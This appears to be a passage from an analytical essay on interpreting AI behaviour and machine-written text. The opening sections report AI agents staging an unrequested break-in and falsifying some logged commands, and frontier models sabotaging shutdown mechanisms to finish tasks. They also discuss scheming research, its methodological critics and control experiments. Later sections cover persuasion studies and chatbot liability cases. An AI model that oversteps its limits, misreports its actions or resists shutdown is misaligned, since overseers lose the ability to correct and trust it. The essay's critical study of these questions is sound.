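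The reports also differ over whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the recorded command or output wasn't the real one. All of these were small and obvious tests, and neither report describes an agent successfully changing earlier entries. OpenAI's monitors may use different records, or OpenAI may have been referring only to changes made after the fact. Either way, an investigator can't assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

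Both reports found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive people, as opposed to software. This is only partly reassuring, because the searches relied largely on agents writing down such aims, and models can represent that they are being tested without mentioning it.

Access to the chains of thought changed one earlier interpretation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part.

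### The comparison with ape-language research

A year before the incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warned against reading too much into this kind of material. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have.

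The best-known subject, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This became famous as the invention of a new phrase, but a single occasion can't show whether she was combining the signs or signing "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest utterance, of 16 signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange me". Terrace proposed that Nim had learned that making lots of signs got him the orange sooner. On this account, Nim kept making the signs because they had got him food, and nothing in the record required grammar to explain it.

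Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** Papers quote striking passages from a few transcripts, which don't show how common the behaviour is.
- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, the prompt told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and the model then sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Without suitable comparisons, one can't tell how much of this was obedience.
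- **Mental vocabulary.** Researchers have written that transcripts make it clear that models "understand that they are scheming", which assumes that a chain of thought reports what a model understands.

They add that researchers seldom specify which duller explanation they are trying to rule out.

Some of these criticisms apply to the METR report. It describes agents as excited, altruistic and reluctant, mainly because they wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" and "We'll honor." People use these words to express excitement and to keep a promise, but their presence in a log doesn't establish that the agents had such feelings or motives. The report also gives totals, uses random samples and describes its own errors, however, which is more than most ape researchers did before Terrace.

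One good reply to the comparison is that a single case is enough to show that something can happen. This incident shows that agents can organise a break-in that nobody asked for, and Hugging Face's own records confirm that the break-in took place. Anecdotes are much weaker evidence about how often agents would do this, or why. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early reports can be useful, and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

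Nobody prompted these agents the way Nim's trainers prompted him, either. The agents' instructions allowed only one method of attack on one target. But people had built the test, and its impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating without anyone suggesting it.

Mental words such as "wants" can be defended as a way of making predictions. Someone who says that an agent wants to know how the scorer works is predicting that it will skip an answer key and open a file describing the scorer. This use of "wants" is legitimate as long as somebody checks the prediction and is willing to drop the word if it fails.

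### Changing the instructions to test an explanation

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models simple problems and warned them partway through that their machine would shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the problems.

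Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down while working on a set of problems. A person who did this might be trying to stay alive, but the paper considers a different explanation, that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and put the wrong instruction first. In its reasoning, the model treated the problems as its main goal. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

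The rewritten prompt tested an explanation that the model's reasoning had suggested. It is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. A model that resisted to preserve itself would have the same reason to resist after the instructions changed, whereas a model that was confused about priorities would not.

The result doesn't rule out a weak form of self-preservation, which might give way whenever an instruction is clear enough. Ambiguity also doesn't explain all the resistance in the larger set of trials. With some of OpenAI's reasoning models, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but often didn't eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks* also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, although one would expect an instruction there to carry more weight. A useful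 further test would be to let the model finish all the problems before warning it. If it still disabled the shutdown, unfinished work couldn't be the reason.

Researchers could investigate the Hugging Face agents in a similar way, by giving new agents the same impossible tasks and a full description of a strict scorer. If METR's reading is right, fewer agents should then look for information elsewhere. The description should make little difference if the agents are mainly looking for solutions. In a related comparison by OpenAI, agents attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often when they had the system prompt and supporting software of its coding product, Codex. That is encouraging for safety, but several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show what the agents were looking for.

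### Two tests for a message between agents

Researchers can study messages between agents without attributing motives to the agents. The approach comes from signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms developed in *Signals* (2010). In the simplest game, a sender observes which of two states the world is in and produces one of two signals. A receiver, who observes only the signal, chooses one of two acts, and both players benefit if the act suits the state. Skyrms showed that the players can arrive at a working code by repeating whatever has succeeded. They don't need to intend anything or represent each other's minds. He measured the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the states.

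Ryan Lowe and colleagues turned this into two tests for artificial agents in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019):

- **Sender test** ("positive signalling"): does the message depend on the sender's state, meaning what it has observed or is about to do?
- **Receiver test** ("positive listening"): does the message change what the receiver does?

Researchers trained agents to play simple games and found a case in which messages passed only the sender test. The messages predicted what their senders would do next but had no effect on the other player.

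Suppose one agent can see whether a shared file is in use, and either posts HOLD or posts nothing. Over 200 occasions, the file is in use 100 times and free 100 times. The agent posts HOLD on 80 of the occasions when the file is in use and on 20 of those when it is free. Without looking at the board, the chance that the file is in use is 50%. After a HOLD it is 80%, and after no HOLD it is 20%. In both cases, the information gained is

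0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

Complete certainty would give 1 bit, and the result would be 0 if the agent posted HOLD equally often in both states. The message therefore passes the sender test.

According to the log, a second agent waits 74% of the time after a HOLD and 26% of the time otherwise. This pattern could come from an agent that obeys HOLD or from one that ignores the board and checks the file itself. Suppose the agent checks the file, waiting 90% of the time when it is in use and 10% when it is free. If the file is in use 80% of the time when HOLD appears and 20% of the time when it doesn't, this agent would wait 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time after a HOLD and 26% of the time otherwise, so the log would look the same. To tell the two agents apart, someone has to rerun the occasions on which HOLD appeared, with the message removed.

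| Second agent | Waits after HOLD | Waits after no HOLD | Waits when HOLD is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the board | 74% | 26% | 26% |
| Checks the file itself | 74% | 26% | 74% |

Only the agent in the first row passes the receiver test. HOLD makes it wait 48 percentage points more often and has no effect on the other agent.

Wijk and colleagues made a rough version of the receiver test by having a model score messages from 1 to 5 according to how much each reader changed its behaviour. Since nobody could rerun the main model, these scores can't always distinguish an agent that followed a message from one that would have done the same anyway. The chain of thought sometimes helps. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, wrote that it was unsure whether this was appropriate, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent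 wrote "Clear VETO, do not email." The first agent had been undecided, so the veto probably determined what it did.

Other messages clearly had no such effect. An agent set up a mailbox on the board and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there.

A message can also pass both tests and be false. After two waves of restarts had interrupted the agents' work, one agent estimated when the next wave would come and warned the others. The warning depended on the estimate, and some agents that read it hurried their plans, but no restart came at the predicted time.

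## How readers and courts treat machine text

The false warning about restarts changed what other agents did, and machine-written text can also affect people. People plan around it, change their opinions because of it, and sometimes sue over it. Psychologists have studied whether people call a machine's false statement a lie, and have measured how much conversations with machines change people's minds. Courts have had to decide the legal status of a chatbot's output, usually without asking what the model meant.

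### Whether people say that a robot lied

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave people a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist in London. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he answers, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

Ken was an experienced employee in some versions of the story and an advanced robot in others. In some versions Mary was in her office, while in others she had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happened to be true. Each of the 333 participants read one version and answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Ken lie?"

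When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it happened to be true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though more people said this about the human when the statement was true. The robot received about as much blame as the human.

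Most participants evidently thought someone could lie by saying something true if he believed it was false, and they applied this to the robot too. But the story told them what the robot thought, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can think. The experiment shows that most people will call a machine's statement a lie if they are told the machine believed the opposite, but not what they would say about the refund bot, whose beliefs are in dispute.

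The participants might also have been speaking loosely, as a driver does when she says that her satnav thinks the car is in a field. Kneer cites an earlier study that makes this less likely. People in that study could say that a machine had knowledge or that it had "knowledge" in scare quotes, and most chose the version without scare quotes. Even so, people's sincere beliefs about machines can be wrong.

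### Chatbots, promises and blame

Research on chatbots still lags behind the research that used stories about robots. Kneer now leads a European project on conversations with AI, and HERA's *NIHAI* project page lists studies comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and people as still in preparation. The project has published a finding that people don't always judge AI and humans by the same moral standards. When fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, participants were more likely to say that an AI system should choose the fair option.

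*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* provides a human baseline for judging assertions. Participants read about Bob, who has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version, she has since switched to a German one. In each country, between 75% and 83% of participants still thought Bob should say she drives an American car. They seem to require good reasons for an assertion, but not truth. To run the same experiment on a chatbot, researchers would have to decide what could count as the chatbot's good reasons. A refund date copied from the payment system could plausibly count, but our bot had nothing like that.

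People's reports of "deception" are also hard to interpret when researchers choose the definition. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about deceptive output from ChatGPT. People had most often encountered oversimplified and outdated information. The researchers count any false, inaccurate or misleading information as "banal" deception, so people could report a lot of it without thinking that ChatGPT had tried to mislead them.

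How a model is introduced also affects what people attribute to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions became more inclined to believe that such models have capacities like intentions. The video didn't change the models, so people's answers to "Did it intend to deceive you?" may partly reflect how the model was presented to them.

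*Promises and trust in human-robot interaction* examined how people acted after receiving a promise. Participants played a game in which they could stay in and risk being exploited by a partner, who could first send a non-binding message. A promise from a humanoid robot increased trust only among participants who saw the robot as very similar to a human. The pattern was similar with a human partner, but not with a plain computer. This suggests that the effect of the words "I promise" varies among readers. A customer who thinks she is chatting with an employee may rely on them more than one who knows she isn't.

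In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), people judged three stories about deceptive robots. They accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own abilities. They also usually blamed third parties, such as developers. Kneer asked participants only how much blame *Ken* deserved. Participants who thought the robot's makers were at fault had no way to say so, so the similar blame scores don't show that people hold the robot, rather than its makers, responsible.

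Researchers disagree about whether a robot that expresses emotion deceives people. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, some think such displays leave people open to manipulation, while others see no deception as long as the robot's design gives people accurate expectations of it. On the second view, a shop's refund bot can say "I'm sorry" without deceiving customers if the shop has made clear what they are talking to.

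### Measuring how far text changes people's minds

Researchers can measure how machine text affects readers without settling what the machine is doing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side relative to the control group, in percentage points.

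| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

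In another study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but with so few groups this is weaker evidence than the experiment with shorter replies.

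The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that was inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Kneer's participants knew where Mary was and what Ken thought, but people in a real conversation have to find such things out. Because the participants here mostly failed to do that, their willingness to call false statements lies would not have protected them.

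When the researchers contacted participants in the political studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, there was no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### An effect is not an attempt

These figures describe effects on readers and don't show whether anything was trying to persuade them. The debaters certainly were trying, since they had money at stake. But greater effort need not have a greater effect. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive than before.

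The researchers instructed the models to persuade people by giving them information. One could describe this as the researchers using the models to try to persuade people, or as the models pursuing a goal the researchers gave them. The opinion scores would be the same under either description.

The experiment also can't show how much the instruction to persuade contributed, because the control conversations were about something else. Suppose the same model discussed the same policy with instructions to explain both sides, and opinions moved by 8 points instead of 13. The instruction to persuade would account for 5 points, and the other 8 would come from reading about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which everyday conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views, so chatbots can change opinions without being instructed to persuade.

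The effect also doesn't seem to depend much on what readers think is writing to them. The participants didn't know whether their partner was human. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a separate study in which a chatbot weakened questionable beliefs whether people thought it was a machine or a person. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated a model's mental capacities and then decided whether to revise their choices on its advice. People who thought the model was intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had experiences, such as feelings, took it somewhat less often.

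A chatbot can persuade people who don't think anyone is speaking to them. In this respect it resembles Grice's case of Salome, but Salome could see for herself that John was dead. A reader who believes that a policy cost £3 billion because a chatbot wrote so is trusting the chatbot, even if she thinks of it as more like an encyclopedia than a person.

### A company's responsibility for its chatbot

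In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights to and from Toronto for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

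The Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, applied a test with five parts:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling them a service.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading, as an airline employee had already admitted.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
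- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada's liability did not depend on what its chatbot believed or intended. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether the words came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

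Green and Michel's proxy account leaves open how to interpret a machine that goes beyond its company's commitments, as Air Canada's chatbot did. The tribunal could hold Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation because the mismatch between the chatbot's statement and the airline's commitments made the statement misleading.

The tribunal also didn't find that the chatbot had promised anything. The $650.88 in damages was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, which is also what a kept promise would have been worth to them. In other cases, the loss from relying on a statement can differ from the value of a kept promise. If our customer's refund arrives after ten working days instead of on Friday, a claim like Moffatt's would cover a loss she suffered by relying on the date, such as a late fee on her bill, but it wouldn't make the shop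 pay her by Friday.

The rule resembles the ordinary norm about Bob and Jill's car, since a company that has taken reasonable care isn't negligent even if its statement is false. But in Bob's case the speaker has the good reasons. The tribunal looked instead at the company's care, so it never had to ask whether the chatbot had any reasons.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* carries limited weight. Steve Hedley (2024), in a message under that heading to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model wrote the chatbot's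 answer.

Auditors have adopted a similar approach. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, treats deception as "material conversational misrepresentation". An auditor can identify this from a transcript and supporting documents without knowing the system's intent. A misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. The definition also covers statements that express more certainty than the evidence supports. The bot's "by Friday" would qualify because the shop's policy doesn't rule out Friday but gives the bot no grounds for promising it.

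### What a reasonable reader would take as fact

A Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025 based partly on how a reader would understand ChatGPT's output. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

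The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters. ChatGPT's responses had included warnings that it couldn't open the link Riehl gave it and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. OpenAI also warned users in general that the output could be wrong. Riehl had received fictional responses from ChatGPT before, and he soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The court also ruled for OpenAI on the separate grounds that Walters had not shown the necessary fault or any damages.

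By convention, a sentence saying that a lawsuit accuses a man of embezzlement reports a fact, and the court did not deny this. It asked what a particular kind of reader could reasonably take from the sentence in its setting, so the same words might state a fact in a newspaper but not in that conversation. This test doesn't require anyone to be pretending, so Mallory's account of chatbots as props in a game of make-believe may not support the ruling. A person can read an unreliable witness statement, for example, without pretending.

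Moffatt and Riehl both had information that might have led them to doubt the chatbot. Moffatt had a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal didn't expect Moffatt to check one part of the website against another. Riehl had specific warnings, experience of earlier errors and other documents about the case. The right outcome is less clear when the only warning is a line under the chat window stating that the model can make mistakes. If that warning were enough, a company could avoid liability for almost any false statement by displaying it everywhere.

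Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded readers, who rarely noticed the inaccuracies. This finding is relevant to the legal question but can't settle it, because the reasonable reader is a standard for what people are entitled to believe, and many actual readers will fall short of it. A court that learned how poorly people detect false claims might require more specific warnings, or it might expect readers to be more careful.

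### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was whether a chatbot's words count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the output, partly because users have a right to receive speech, and compared the app to films and video games.

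In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a language model's output as protected speech. The court allowed the company being sued to rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but wanted it to explain why words put together by a language model are speech at all. Comparing the output to video games was not enough, because the output had to be expressive in the way that protected works are. The court let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so it never finally decided whether the output was protected.

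Expressive intent matters here in a way it didn't for Moffatt. A game's designers choose its story and dialogue to convey something, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences its chatbots wrote to a particular user. Knapp and Michaels, who denied that waves could write a poem, would naturally look for an intention here. The company's designers did make choices about how the characters should behave, and a court might find expression in those. The argument from users' rights doesn't depend on the speaker, since a reader might have an interest in receiving a text whether or not anyone meant something by it.

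A court could decide that the output wasn't speech without deciding that it was meaningless. The First Amendment leaves some meaningful language unprotected, such as threats, and protects some things that contain no words, such as instrumental music. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree with the result in Garcia's favour and still consider it irrelevant to their argument.

### What a ruling decides

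Courts classify things to decide who owes what to whom. People can sue a ship under admiralty law without implying that it acted intentionally. A court goes less far when it treats a chatbot's answer as the company's representation, and this also leaves open whether the chatbot asserted anything.

The rulings show that people can settle a lot without answering that question. Moffatt got their money back although nobody had established what the chatbot was trying to do. Löhr's responsibility gap remains where there is no loss to compensate, as when the refund bot promised to be more careful about dates.

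Butlin and Viebahn could accept the ruling and still deny that the chatbot asserted anything, because the penalty fell on Air Canada.
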